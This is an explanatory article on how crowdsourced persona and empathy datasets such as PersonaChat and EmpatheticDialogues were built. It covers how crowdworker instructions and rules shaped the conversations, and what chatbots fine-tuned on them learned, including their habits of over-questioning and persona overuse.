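# Persona and Empathy Datasets for Open-Domain Chatbots, and What Their Instructions to Crowdworkers Taught

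## Why were people paid to write conversations for chatbots?

An open-domain chatbot converses on any subject, unlike a task-oriented system, which only does a specific job such as booking a flight or a table. *Open-domain Dialogue Generation* (Kann, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) describes the chatbot's job as giving fluent, engaging and meaningful replies, often to people who only want to chat. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers, many of them at Facebook AI Research, paid crowdworkers to write such conversations as training material. Crowdworkers take on small paid tasks through an online marketplace, here usually Amazon Mechanical Turk.

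Three of the resulting datasets matter most: PersonaChat, in which two strangers chat in assigned characters; EmpatheticDialogues, in which one person describes an emotional experience and another responds; and BlendedSkillTalk, which mixes personality, empathy and knowledge. Later models have replaced the chatbots trained on them, of which Facebook's BlenderBot (2020) is the best known. *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) rated the conversation of these later models as close to human. The datasets have stayed in use longer. About half of the systems that Chen, Nishida and colleagues (2024) reviewed in *Recent Trends in Personalized Dialogue Generation* were tested on PersonaChat or a version of it, and according to *Wiki-Talkie* (2026), crowdsourced collections still dominate persona research.

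### What chatbots learned from film subtitles and Reddit

Before anyone was paid to write conversations for chatbots, researchers used conversations that already existed. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained a neural network on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. Subtitle files do not mark who is speaking, so the researchers treated every line as a reply to the one before it and trained the network to predict the next line. The results were surprisingly good. The network answered questions it had never seen, and gave its name as Julia and its year of birth as 1977. But it answered "what is your job?" by saying it was a lawyer, and "what do you do?" by saying it was a doctor. Chatbots were already claiming to have human lives before crowdworkers wrote any dialogue for them, but the details were inconsistent.

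Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, who created PersonaChat, attributed this to the training data in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018), because a network trained on thousands of speakers learns an average of them all. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (2016) had offered an earlier remedy. It defined a persona as the character that an artificial agent plays in conversation, and represented each Twitter user's background and style in the training data as a learned list of numbers. Zhang and colleagues used short sentences instead so that a person could read and edit the persona.

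They also complained of evasive answers, the cause of which is better understood. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) found "I don't know" in only 0.45% of its subtitle sentences, yet its network ranked that reply first for both "what is your name?" and "How old are you?". For the first question, "I don't know" had an average log-probability of −0.91 and "My name is Robert" had −1.55, or a typical probability per word of about 0.40 against 0.21. An evasion fits almost any question, while the probability of a specific answer is split among Robert, John and every other name.

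Li and colleagues tried to fix this without new data. If $S$ is the message and $T$ a possible reply, they ranked replies by

$$\log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)$$

so that a reply lost points for being likely whatever the message, with $\lambda$ setting the size of the penalty. Replies became more varied. The formula does nothing, however, to keep a lawyer from turning into a doctor.

Networks of the time also had little memory. They used only the most recent part of a conversation and kept no record of anything earlier. A written persona helps a little, since the program can reread it at every turn, but paid conversations did not solve the problem. BlenderBot could still take in only 128 tokens of history (a token is a word or part of a word) and kept nothing from previous chats.

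The last fault was nastiness. Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, worried that networks trained on internet talk would pick up its "aggressive and callous" replies. Filtering can remove some of these replies. *DialoGPT* (2019) filtered heavily, cutting a Reddit scrape down to 147 million dialogues by removing, among other things, replies containing blocklisted phrases, whole forums with a bad reputation, and replies made almost entirely of very common three-word sequences. But a blocklist misses cruelty expressed in ordinary words, and filtering can't add patient listeners to a scrape that has none. Zhang and colleagues concluded that part of the trouble was the lack of any good public dataset of casual conversation, so they commissioned one.

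### Why fine-tuning copies manner as well as content

Paying people to write conversations is expensive, so there were never enough of them to teach a neural network English. By 2020, developers usually trained chatbots in two steps. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) first trained BlenderBot to predict 1.5 billion Reddit comments from the threads above them. This step, called pre-training, teaches a model grammar, facts and how conversations tend to go. They then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Their four crowdsourced datasets together held about 460,000 utterances, roughly one for every 3,000 Reddit comments.

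Both steps use the same objective. Let $x$ be the conversation so far and $y$ the reply that a person actually wrote, with tokens $y_1, y_2$ and so on. Training adjusts the network to make this sum as small as possible:

$$-\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The only training objective is to raise the probability of the token the person chose, with no term for truth, tact or usefulness.

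In EmpatheticDialogues, one worker writes "I finally got promoted today at work!" and another answers "Congrats! That's great!" Training on this pair makes a model more likely to offer congratulations after news of a promotion, which is content. It also makes the model more likely to copy the reply's manner, which is three words with two exclamation marks, no question about the new job and no doubt that the promotion is good news. The training formula doesn't separate content from manner, because both are in the same tokens. The model can learn the reply's length too, since the end of a message is another token to predict.

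One pair changes a program very little, but thousands of pairs from workers who all read the same instructions change it a good deal, and the program can repeat a habit more often than the workers did. If six listeners in ten open with congratulations, a program that always gives its most likely reply will open that way every time. Something like this happened in BlenderBot's conversations with crowdworkers. Roller and colleagues counted "Do you have" 110 times in 100 conversations, against 6 times in the same amount of talk between people, and "have any hobbies" 34 times against none. They attributed this mainly to the search for high-probability replies, and the counts do not show how much the fine-tuning data contributed.

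A before-and-after comparison better isolates the effect of the data. Roller and colleagues gave a small network the same conversation openings, taken from a version of PersonaChat, before and after fine-tuning it on crowdworkers' conversations. An automatic classifier flagged 12.1% of its replies as unsafe before and 1.6% after. The crowdworkers had been explicitly told to avoid toxic language, and the network learned their restraint from the conversations without seeing the instructions. On openings from Reddit the drop was smaller, from 17.8% to 9.5%, so some of the network's earlier behavior remained.

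Newer language models still learn how to converse from examples. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, moved a small language model to a conversational tone with as few as 100 examples and found no loss in the quality of the content. Large models in 2026 also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, but they still train on chosen examples first. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists multi-turn dialogue and role-play among the material for its first training stage, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes adding a few demonstrations for each principle the developers meant to reinforce later. However, language models now write much of the training dialogue, as Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) describe in *PersonaFactory*.

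### How researchers scored the results

Chatbots of this period were mainly of two kinds. Retrieval models choose a reply from a stored set of utterances, typically everything in the training data, while generative models write a reply word by word. A retrieval model's replies are fluent because they are crowdworkers' own sentences, repeated exactly, but it has no relevant reply when the stored utterances do not cover a subject.

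Two automatic measures recur in this literature.

- **Perplexity** measures how poorly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning took one version of BlenderBot from 15.7 to 8.7 on persona conversations.
- **Hits@1** is the share of cases in which a model ranks the true reply first among a fixed number of candidates. In PersonaChat there were 20, the true reply and 19 from other conversations, so guessing scores 5%.

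Both measures reward a model for writing like the workers, so they can't reveal a fault that the training and test sets share. If the instructions gave the workers an odd habit, a model that copies it will score better, because the test conversations come from workers with the same instructions.

Zhang and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with several models and rate how engaging each was from 1 to 5. Models trained on Twitter or subtitles averaged between 1.75 and 2.22, models trained on PersonaChat between 3.13 and 3.88, and real people 4.25. This large gap was the early case for paying people to write conversations. But the test somewhat favored the PersonaChat models, because the judges chatted under almost the same set-up as the workers who wrote the training conversations, in which two strangers play assigned characters and get to know each other.

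Ratings from 1 to 5 have a further weakness, which is that some judges are generous and others are not. Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, replaced them with pairwise human evaluation. A judge reads two complete conversations side by side, attends to one marked speaker in each, and answers a single question, such as which of the two they would prefer to talk to for a long conversation. The wording matters more than one would like. When the researchers asked which speaker was more boring, about 70% of judges agreed; a question that set an interesting speaker against a boring one brought agreement to 87%. (Each wording got only about 20 answers, all on one pair of conversations, so the exact figures are soft.)

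People do not always prefer the chatbot with lower perplexity. BlenderBot's largest version had lower perplexity than the middle-sized one, but judges who compared the two directly chose the middle-sized one 56% of the time.

### Instruction, example, enforced rule and filter

If a chatbot picks up the writing habits of its crowdworkers, the source of those habits matters. Workers brought some habits with them. Others came from the task's designers, who can steer workers in several different ways. PersonaChat has an example of each except filtering, which EmpatheticDialogues illustrates.

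An **instruction** is what the designer tells workers in words. PersonaChat's deliberately short instruction told paired workers to "chat with the other person naturally and try to get to know each other". Workers can misread, forget or ignore an instruction.

An **example** shows workers what a finished piece looks like. The people who wrote PersonaChat's character descriptions saw one, about a vegetarian who likes swimming and the band Maroon 5, whose father used to work for Ford and who has a new job in advertising design. The instructions asked for a character in five sentences and did not ask for a diet, a hobby or a parent's employer, but a worker in a hurry could easily conclude from the example that such details were wanted.

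An **enforced rule** is a limit that the collection software imposes, such as PersonaChat's maximum of 15 words per message. Workers can't simply disregard it, as they can an instruction. PersonaChat's designers used both to keep workers from copying their character descriptions into the chat. They told workers not to do it, and they wrote code that returned an error to anyone who tried.

Payment influences what workers write, and filtering determines which conversations are kept. Zhang and colleagues paid a bonus for high-quality dialogues, which rewards whatever the person awarding it considers high quality. Rashkin and colleagues, who built EmpatheticDialogues, limited their most active workers to 100 conversations each after the first 10,000 or so, and checked samples of their work by hand. Filtering can be the hardest influence to trace afterwards, because a published dataset contains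 only the conversations that were kept.

For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on data collection projects. They list guidelines, interface, choice of workers, payment and filtering as separate decisions that shape a dataset, many of which published studies never document. They also warn that agreement among workers does not prove quality, since people can all follow an unclear instruction in the same way. In conversation data, a uniform style may therefore reflect the task instructions rather than how people talk.

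The distinction matters in practice because each influence needs a different fix. A friendlier instruction will not lengthen messages that the software limits to 15 words, and raising that limit may do nothing if messages are short because the example was short. In one case from Zhang and colleagues, giving a model the other speaker's persona barely helped it predict the next line, apparently because most workers talked about themselves. The researchers conceded that such a result was "skewed by the particular instructions" and wrote that it would likely have changed if they had told workers to ask about the other person's interests.

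## How was PersonaChat built, and what did it teach?

Zhang and colleagues collected PersonaChat in three stages.

First, workers invented 1,155 characters, each described in about five sentences. The researchers wanted typical topics of human interest that a speaker could bring up in a chat, and told workers to leave out personal information. They capped each sentence at 15 words because long descriptions would bore later workers and make the task harder for machines. The only example they gave was the vegetarian whose father used to work for Ford. Of the sixteen personas printed in the paper, at least three give a parent's job (one father has a car dealership) and five name a favorite food, sport, animal or season. The sample is small and selected, and people might mention such things unprompted. The researchers collected no personas without the example for comparison.

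Next, new workers rewrote every persona. "I like basketball" could become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan", since the same person might well say both. The software warned anyone who reused a significant word from the original. The researchers added this stage because people tend to repeat the words in front of them, even when asked not to. A program could then find the right reply just by matching words. The rewritten personas were for training and testing programs, and the people who chatted never saw them.

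Finally, the researchers paired workers at random, gave each an original persona and had them chat. This produced 10,907 conversations containing 162,064 messages.

### What the rules were for

The researchers deliberately kept the main instruction very short, telling crowdworkers to chat naturally and get to know each other. This made every conversation a first meeting, so the data are full of greetings and talk about jobs, pets and hobbies, but contain no quarrels, requests for help or conversations between old friends.

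In an early trial, workers talked too much about their own characters, so the researchers added a second instruction: "both ask questions and answer questions of your chat partner". They thought this helped, but they still found that most speakers in the finished dataset concentrated on themselves. The instruction probably encouraged speakers to state a fact and then return the question.

The paper gives no separate reason for the 15-word limit on messages, which leaves room for about one fact and one short question. It also doesn't explain the minimum conversation length, which the software set at random between six and eight turns for each worker. If the three lengths were equally likely, the average minimum was 14 messages per conversation. *RealPersonaChat* (Yamashita, Inoue and colleagues, 2023) reports that PersonaChat conversations average 14.9 messages. Most pairs therefore seem to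 have stopped almost as soon as they could, since people paid by the task have little reason to continue.

The ban on copying had the same purpose as the rewritten personas, but the software only checked for matching text, so workers could get past the check by rephrasing. The paper gives no criteria for the quality bonus.

### One conversation, rule by rule

The paper includes one conversation along with both speakers' personas. One speaker skis, has an unhappy marriage, has been to Mexico four times this year, hates Mexican food and likes Cheetos. The other is an artist who has four children and a new cat, walks for exercise and loves *Game of Thrones*.

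| Instruction or rule | What it may account for |
|---|---|
| Get to know each other | The greetings at the start; "How old are your children?" |
| Both ask and answer questions | The artist gives the children's ages and adds "You?"; later, "Do you watch Game of Thrones?" |
| Play the assigned character | Mentions of children, Cheetos, painting and *Game of Thrones* |
| Do not copy the persona | "I am an artist" turns into "I usually spend my time painting" |
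| At most 15 words per message | The longest message has 14 words |
| At least six to eight turns each | Each speaker sends six messages, and the chat stops without a goodbye |

None of these attributions is certain, because strangers greet each other and ask about children even without instructions. The omissions are more revealing. The pair never mention the marriage or the four trips to a country whose food the traveler hates, though either would have been a better topic than Cheetos. They move from children to popcorn to Cheetos to television in a few short messages. *TransferTransfo* (2019), which describes a chatbot trained on PersonaChat, notes the dataset's "rapid turns of topics".

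The skier also claims to have no children and little time for television, neither of which is in the persona. Five sentences can't cover everything a stranger might ask, so workers made up the rest, and a chatbot trained on their conversations will learn to do the same.

### How a program uses a persona

The simplest method is to put the persona in front of the conversation, so that the network reads "I am an artist" before it reads "Hi". Zhang and colleagues also tried attention, which gives more weight to the persona sentences most relevant to the conversation at that moment. Let $q$ be a list of numbers representing the conversation so far, and $p_i$ a similar list for the $i$-th persona sentence. The program computes

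$$q^+ = q + \sum_i s_i p_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,\,p_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,\,p_j)}}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when two lists point in similar directions. The weights $s_i$ add up to 1. A retrieval model then picks the stored reply most similar to $q^+$. Suppose that one sentence out of five has a similarity of 0.8 to the conversation and the other four have 0. The relevant sentence gets 36% of the weight and each of the others gets 16%, so the irrelevant ones still have some influence on the reply.

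Adding the persona to the start of its input made the generative model slightly worse, raising its perplexity from 38.1 to 40.5, while using attention over the persona lowered it to 34.5. The retrieval model with attention improved far more, with hits@1 rising from 31.8% without a persona to 50.9% with one.

Most of that gain disappeared when the researchers used the rewritten personas instead, and the score fell to 35.4%. A simpler program that only matched words scored 21.4% without personas, 41.0% with the original ones and 20.7% with the rewritten ones. Much of the benefit therefore came from workers reusing words from their personas. The ban on copying could stop them from pasting in a sentence, but it could hardly stop them from naming a show their persona liked, such as *Game of Thrones*.

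The human ratings, from 1 to 5, covered fluency and consistency as well as engagingness.

| Partner | Fluency | Engagingness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model, no persona | 3.17 | 3.18 | 2.98 |
| Generative model with persona | 3.08 | 3.13 | 3.14 |
| Retrieval model, no persona | 3.81 | 3.88 | 3.36 |
| Retrieval model with persona | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.44 |
| Another worker with persona | 4.31 | 4.25 | 4.36 |

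Zhang and colleagues concluded that personas made the models more consistent but not more engaging. The evidence for the gain in consistency is weak, because each figure comes from about 100 conversations and individual scores varied so much (a standard deviation of about 1.3) that gains of 0.08 and 0.16 could easily be chance. The retrieval model's loss of 0.38 in engagingness is harder to attribute to chance. Personas clearly made the character recognizable. When judges were shown two personas, they picked the retrieval model's own 81% of the time, compared with 59% when the model had no persona to work from.

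A small experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that the chatbot with a persona was less engaging because it talked about itself too much. The researchers had a program guess the human partner's persona from the chatbot's messages alone. The program was wrong about 25% of the time when the chatbot had a persona and 11% when it did not, so the chatbot without a persona was apparently responding more to the other person's interests. In the early trial, people who were given a persona had also talked about themselves too much.

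### ConvAI2 and the chatbot that asked too many questions

PersonaChat became the standard test for this kind of chatbot through ConvAI2, a 2018 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. ParlAI, the software platform that distributes both PersonaChat and the competition's dataset, describes the competition's dataset as larger, but the difference is mostly due to how conversations were counted. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) lists 17,878 training conversations, exactly twice PersonaChat's 8,939, but the same 131,438 messages. It seems to count each conversation twice, once for each speaker. The new material was a hidden test set of 1,015 conversations.

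Twenty-three teams entered. The company Hugging Face won easily on the automatic measures, with a perplexity of 16.3, compared with 29.0 for the next best team, and a hits@1 of 80.7%. But crowdworkers who chatted with the finalists preferred a team called Lost in Conversation, whose hits@1 was only 17.1%. They gave it 3.11 out of 4 for enjoyment, against 2.68 for Hugging Face and 3.48 for people. A third automatic measure, which counts the words a reply shares with the true one, was an even worse guide. The organizers found that answering every message with "i am you to do and your is like" would have beaten every team on that measure.

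To find out why people liked Hugging Face's chatbot less, two annotators read a sample of conversations without knowing which team had built each chatbot. A common complaint was that Hugging Face's asked too many questions. In 100 conversations, it opened a message with a word such as "what" or "how" 107 times, compared with 12 for people. Judges also recognized its persona 98% of the time, compared with 96% for real people. A high recognition rate isn't necessarily good, because Dinan and colleagues often saw models repeat their persona sentences almost word for word, which makes a character easy to identify but dull to talk to.

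*What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) found a question mark in 28.8% of the workers' messages and in 50.0% of those from its own model, once the model had been stopped from repeating itself. The model had learned to ask questions from the workers but did so more often than they did, so the human data alone do not explain the questioning. Its questions were often generic, and it might respond to a remark on any subject with "Do you have any pets?"

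They then trained versions of the model to ask questions at different rates and had more than 100 workers judge each one. The most engaging version asked a question in 65.7% of its messages, more than twice the human rate, though judges thought a version that asked one in 48.9% listened best. Even when a chatbot asked something in nearly every message, only 11.9% of judges said it asked too many questions. This seems to conflict with the complaints about Hugging Face. Perhaps people mind repeated or irrelevant questions more than frequent ones, but neither study tested that directly.

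See and colleagues warned that people might be less patient with a chatbot in real life, because the judges in their study were instructed to get to know their chat partner. A chatbot that asks about hobbies helps the judge do that.

### Personas from Reddit and conversations that resume

Mazaré, Humeau and colleagues (2018), in *Training Millions of Personalized Dialogue Agents*, avoided role-play by collecting personas from Reddit. From each user's comments, they kept sentences of 4 to 20 words that contained "I" or "my", at least one verb, and a noun, pronoun or adjective. This gave them five million personas and 700 million conversations, though some sentences, such as "I am feeling happy today", described only a passing state.

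Personas helped here too. With up to 100 sentences about the user, the best model picked the true reply from 100 candidates 74.4% of the time, compared with 69.1% without a persona. Choosing the sentences carefully hardly mattered, since random sentences from the same user gave 73.8%. Random sentences from other people lowered the score to 66.9%, so the benefit came from information about the individual.

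The researchers also tried keeping only the sentences that most resembled PersonaChat's. That lowered the score from 74.4% to 72.5%, and they suggested that PersonaChat's idea of a persona might be too narrow. People describe themselves by more than their hobbies and relatives. In *Persona-based Dialogue Response Generation Using Personal Facts and Personality Traits*, Su, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2024) later made the related complaint that such datasets consist mainly of facts, such as owning a dog, and include little about temperament, such as a tendency to go along with other people's opinions.

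Reddit data still could not replace PersonaChat. When a model had to pick the right PersonaChat reply from 20 candidates, it was correct 25.6% of the time after training only on Reddit, 42.1% after training only on PersonaChat, and 60.7% after training on Reddit and then fine-tuning on PersonaChat. The millions of Reddit conversations helped, but they did not teach the model the style of the crowdworkers' chats.

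Multi-Session Chat addressed a different limit of PersonaChat, whose strangers never meet again. Xu, Szlam and Weston (2021), in *Beyond Goldfish Memory*, used PersonaChat conversations as first meetings and paid workers to write up to four more sessions. They told workers to chat "as if you were catching up since last time you two spoke", after an imaginary gap of one to seven hours or days. Keeping the same pairs together for weeks was impractical, so new workers often took over the characters, relying on summaries that other workers had written. Playing assigned roles also meant that workers didn't have to reveal anything about their own lives.

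A model trained only on PersonaChat did worse on second sessions than on first ones, with a perplexity of 11.4 compared with 8.2. Adding second sessions to the training data lowered second-session perplexity to 9.2. In live conversations, BlenderBot mentioned something from the other speaker's earlier sessions in 14.5% of its replies. Fine-tuning on Multi-Session Chat raised this to 21.8%, even though the model's context was still limited to 128 tokens. A version that also stored summaries of past sessions reached 33.8%, and its average rating was 3.65 out of 5, compared with 3.14 for BlenderBot. Some of the apparent self-absorption therefore came from a shortage of training examples in which people followed up on what they had heard before.

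### What changes when people speak as themselves

Playing a character takes effort. In an interview in *When Crowd Meets Persona* (2023), a participant in another persona project described having trouble pretending to be a real painter. RealPersonaChat makes it possible to see how such pretending affects a conversation.

Yamashita and colleagues recruited 233 Japanese speakers, had each write ten sentences about themselves, and collected 14,000 conversations between them. Participants chose their own topics and were not told to use their personas. The researchers compared the results with JPersonaChat, a Japanese dataset in which workers played characters translated from PersonaChat.

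The people playing roles mentioned their personas much more. Words from the speaker's persona made up 13.6% of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in JPersonaChat and 3.8% in RealPersonaChat. But the second figure includes a correction for the length of the personas, which were about three times as long in RealPersonaChat and so offered more words to match. Without the correction it would be about 11%. Correcting makes sense if most matches are accidental, but it exaggerates the difference if people bring up a few facts about themselves however long the list is. The true gap probably lies somewhere in between. (For nouns alone it is clearer, at 14.6% against 2.6%, or about 8% uncorrected.)

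In another test, which needed no such correction, outside readers saw a conversation and two personas and had to say which persona belonged to one of the speakers. They were right 82% of the time for people playing roles and 61% for people speaking as themselves, compared with 50% for guessing. People evidently don't reveal much of their own profile in a casual chat. Readers also found the conversations between people speaking as themselves slightly more satisfying (4.29 out of 5, against 4.03 for role-play) and about equally coherent and informative.

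This is good evidence that assigned roles lead people to announce their characters' traits, but the two datasets also differed in other ways. RealPersonaChat's conversations averaged 30 messages to JPersonaChat's 12, and the messages were shorter. The same two people could also talk up to 40 times, and people have little reason to recite a profile to someone they have already talked to many times. A cleaner experiment would give the same people the same rules and vary only whether they played themselves.

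The result also changes what some earlier scores mean. Persona detection scores are higher when a character is easier to recognize, and people playing roles in PersonaChat scored 95%. If readers can identify real speakers only 61% of the time, a chatbot that behaved like an ordinary person would do badly on that test.

### PersonaChat in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these datasets, now mostly to test large language models that have had little or no training on them. *EventWeave* (2025) describes Multi-Session Chat as a way to study coherence over long conversations, and *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations* (2026) uses it to test memory. People wrote these conversations while playing invented characters, often taking over a role from someone else, and the days between sessions were imagined, so the second paper's description of them as "authentic" is generous.

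The main complaint about chatbots has also changed since 2018, from failing to keep to a character to bringing up the character when it isn't relevant. In *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation*, Shin, Lee and Lim (2026) gave PersonaChat personas to four older language models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1, and examined their replies when the other speaker raised a subject the persona did not cover. On a measure of persona overuse, the models averaged 0.82 with one irrelevant persona sentence in the prompt and 0.90 with the full persona. In one exchange, Llama 3.1 answered a question about knitting by mentioning its character's tattoo.

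The standard consistency measures reward this. When the topic was unrelated to the persona, one measure rose from 0.52 with a single irrelevant sentence to 0.92 with the full persona, although the best reply would have mentioned none of it. Shin and colleagues suspect that language models treat a persona as a list of instructions because their training rewards them for meeting every condition in a prompt. The crowdworkers of 2018 were in a similar position, since their persona was part of a paid assignment.

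The researchers reduced the problem by changing the model's internal activity instead of its prompt. They measured how that activity differed between a full persona and only the relevant sentences, averaged the difference over many conversations, and subtracted the average from the model's activity while it wrote replies. On PersonaChat, this lowered Llama 3.1's overuse score from 0.92 to 0.74, and human judges found the altered replies more appropriate in 76% of comparisons.

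Measuring appropriateness automatically is still difficult. Shin and colleagues proposed a score that penalizes both too much and too little use of a persona, but its correlation with human judgments was only 0.09 (the older measures were closer to zero). Language models are not yet dependable judges either. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested whether five of them could do a related task, judging if a reply makes proper use of what a chatbot knows about its user. When a reply used too little of that information, the models often detected a problem but labeled it as overuse.

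## How were the empathetic listener dialogues built, and how empathetic are they?

EmpatheticDialogues gave one of the two people in each conversation the job of listening, whereas PersonaChat's workers mostly talked about themselves. Rashkin and colleagues wanted chatbots to notice what a person feels and acknowledge it, but little existing material was suitable for training them to do this. In DailyDialog, a set of about 13,000 conversations from websites for learners of English, only about 5% of utterances have an emotion label other than "none" or "happy". Public social media posts were a poor substitute because people tend to save their more intense and negative feelings for private messages.

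### What the listener knew

The researchers hired 810 US workers, who wrote 24,850 conversations. Each worker chose an emotion word from a short list and described, in one to three sentences, a situation in which they had felt that way. Two workers then had two short chats. Each worker was the speaker in one chat, talking about their own situation, and the listener in the other.

The listener saw only the speaker's messages, not the emotion word or the written description, and chatbots trained on the data had the same restriction. This helps explain why listeners ask so many questions. One speaker mentioned having to make a dreadful phone call the next day, and the listener, who couldn't know about the late rent, answered "Oh no, about what?" In nine of the ten randomly chosen conversations included in the paper, the listener's first message contains a question.

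Rashkin and colleagues told workers to be empathetic but do not give the wording of that instruction or say whether workers saw an example. It is therefore harder to connect a habit in the data to a particular instruction than it is with PersonaChat.

There were 32 emotion labels, about half of them unpleasant. Some were much more popular than others, so after the first rounds the software offered newcomers only the three labels that workers had chosen least overall, and offered returning workers labels they had rarely used themselves. This was meant to give chatbots enough examples of rare feelings. The final shares ran from 1.9% for "faithful" to 5.1% for "surprised", where an even split would give 3.1%. But terror is almost as common in the data as sadness, and workers had to come up with stories about it. The ten printed conversations include two "terrified" stories, one about a bat on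 a porch and the other about a brother who jumped out at the speaker.

Conversations could run from four to eight messages and averaged 4.31. Welivita and Pu (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations*, found that about 77% had no more than four messages and 1.4% reached eight. As in PersonaChat, most pairs stopped as soon as they could. In a four-message chat the listener speaks twice, which is enough to react and ask a question but not to help the speaker work through a problem.

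A few workers also wrote a large share of the data. The median worker took part in 8 conversations and the average worker in 61, so the habits of those few probably influenced much of the dataset. Rashkin and colleagues kept all of each speaker's stories in the same part of the data, so that models would be tested on new stories. They did not do this for listeners, so a model could still score better by copying a particular listener's phrases.

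### Good news and bad news

For each emotion, the paper lists the three content words that speakers and listeners used most. These are some of them.

| Emotion | Speakers | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Proud | got, happy, really | that's, great, good |
| Content | i'm, life, happy | good, that's, great |
| Afraid | scared, i'm, night | oh, scary, that's |
| Furious | mad, car, someone | oh, that's, get |
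| Ashamed | feel, bad, felt | oh, that's, i'm |
| Sad | really, away, get | sorry, oh, hear |
| Devastated | got, really, sad | sorry, oh, hear |

"That's" is among the listeners' top three words for 26 of the 32 emotions. "Oh" is in the top three for 15 of the 16 unpleasant emotions, and "good" for 14 of the other 16. Apparently, listeners often only had to work out whether the news was good or bad. But word counts make the replies look more alike than they were, because they leave out the details specific to each story.

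### Did training on these conversations work?

Rashkin and colleagues took models trained on 1.7 billion Reddit conversations and fine-tuned them on EmpatheticDialogues. Training the generative model on Reddit took two days on 32 processors, and fine-tuning it took about an hour on one. Crowdworkers then rated replies on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Source of the reply | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
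|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model, Reddit only | 2.31 | 2.21 | 3.89 |
| Generative model, fine-tuned | 3.25 | 3.33 | 4.30 |
| Retrieval model, Reddit only, choosing Reddit replies | 2.82 | 3.03 | 4.14 |
| Retrieval model, Reddit only, choosing workers' replies | 3.45 | 3.55 | 4.47 |
| Retrieval model, fine-tuned, choosing Reddit replies | 2.51 | 2.90 | 4.04 |
| Retrieval model, fine-tuned, choosing workers' replies | 3.76 | 3.76 | 4.37 |
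| Human listener | 4.19 | 4.55 | 4.68 |

Fine-tuning closed half of the gap in empathy between the generative model and human listeners. When told that someone had come to the door with a gun, the model answered "I'm not sure if you're joking or not" before fine-tuning and "Oh no! What did you do?" afterwards.

Fine-tuning did not help a retrieval model that still had to choose from Reddit replies. Its empathy score fell from 2.82 to 2.51, though with a standard error of about 0.12 on each figure, the fall could be chance. Without fine-tuning, the model's score rose from 2.82 to 3.45 when it could choose from the workers' replies. Most of the gain therefore came from having empathetic replies to choose from.

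Knowing the speaker's emotion seems to have mattered less than one would expect. The researchers tried adding a predicted emotion word, such as "proud", to the start of a message and, for comparison, a topic predicted by a program trained on newsgroup posts. With a larger retrieval model, the emotion word raised the empathy score from 3.71 to 3.93, and the topic raised it to 4.03. The difference between 3.93 and 4.03 is well within the margin of error.

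### What the ratings could not detect

The 221 raters judged single replies, each from a randomly selected model, so they could not tell whether a model gave everyone the same answer. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems*, reviewed 21 systems and found that most evaluations had this weakness. They argue that a program with only two replies, "I'm happy to hear that" and "I'm sorry to hear that", could score well. They did not test such a program, but some real systems were closer to it than their published scores suggested.

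Nine systems trained on EmpatheticDialogues, including the original one, replied to the same 5,255 prompts. Human listeners had written 5,201 different replies to these prompts. Four of the systems produced between 795 and 1,009 different replies, the original produced 2,614, and two came close to the human figure. People began their replies with 407 different words, while eight of the nine systems used between 10 and 37. The workers may have favored certain phrases, but they repeated whole replies far less often than most of the systems did.

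Lee and colleagues also measured how specific the replies were. If $R$ is the number of replies and $c_w$ the number that contain the word $w$, the word's score is

$$\mathrm{NIDF}(w) = \frac{\mathrm{IDF}(w) - \mathrm{IDF}_{\min}}{\mathrm{IDF}_{\max} - \mathrm{IDF}_{\min}}, \qquad \mathrm{IDF}(w) = \log\frac{R}{c_w}$$

so the commonest word gets 0 and the rarest gets 1. Suppose that the commonest word appears in 5,000 of 10,000 replies and the rarest in one. A word that appears in ten then scores 0.73. A reply's score is the average over its words, so "I'm sorry to hear that" scores very low. All nine systems scored below the human listeners. Four of the later ones scored below the original system, despite additions such as emotion detection and databases of common sense.

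There is also some doubt about what the raters' empathy scores measured. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had communication experts, crowdworkers and language models judge 200 conversations from four datasets, including EmpatheticDialogues. The researchers measured agreement using weighted kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

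Of the four sets of rating questions, the one from EmpatheticDialogues had the lowest agreement among experts, averaging 0.41, and much of that was due to its fluency question. On the empathy question, pairs of experts agreed reasonably well (0.51 to 0.62), but crowdworkers hardly agreed with the experts (0.15), and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with them only moderately (0.35). Across all 21 questions, the model matched the experts about as closely as they matched each other. It did best on questions about something visible in the text, such as whether the listener had encouraged the other person to say more, which is much less vague than whether a reply shows "understanding."

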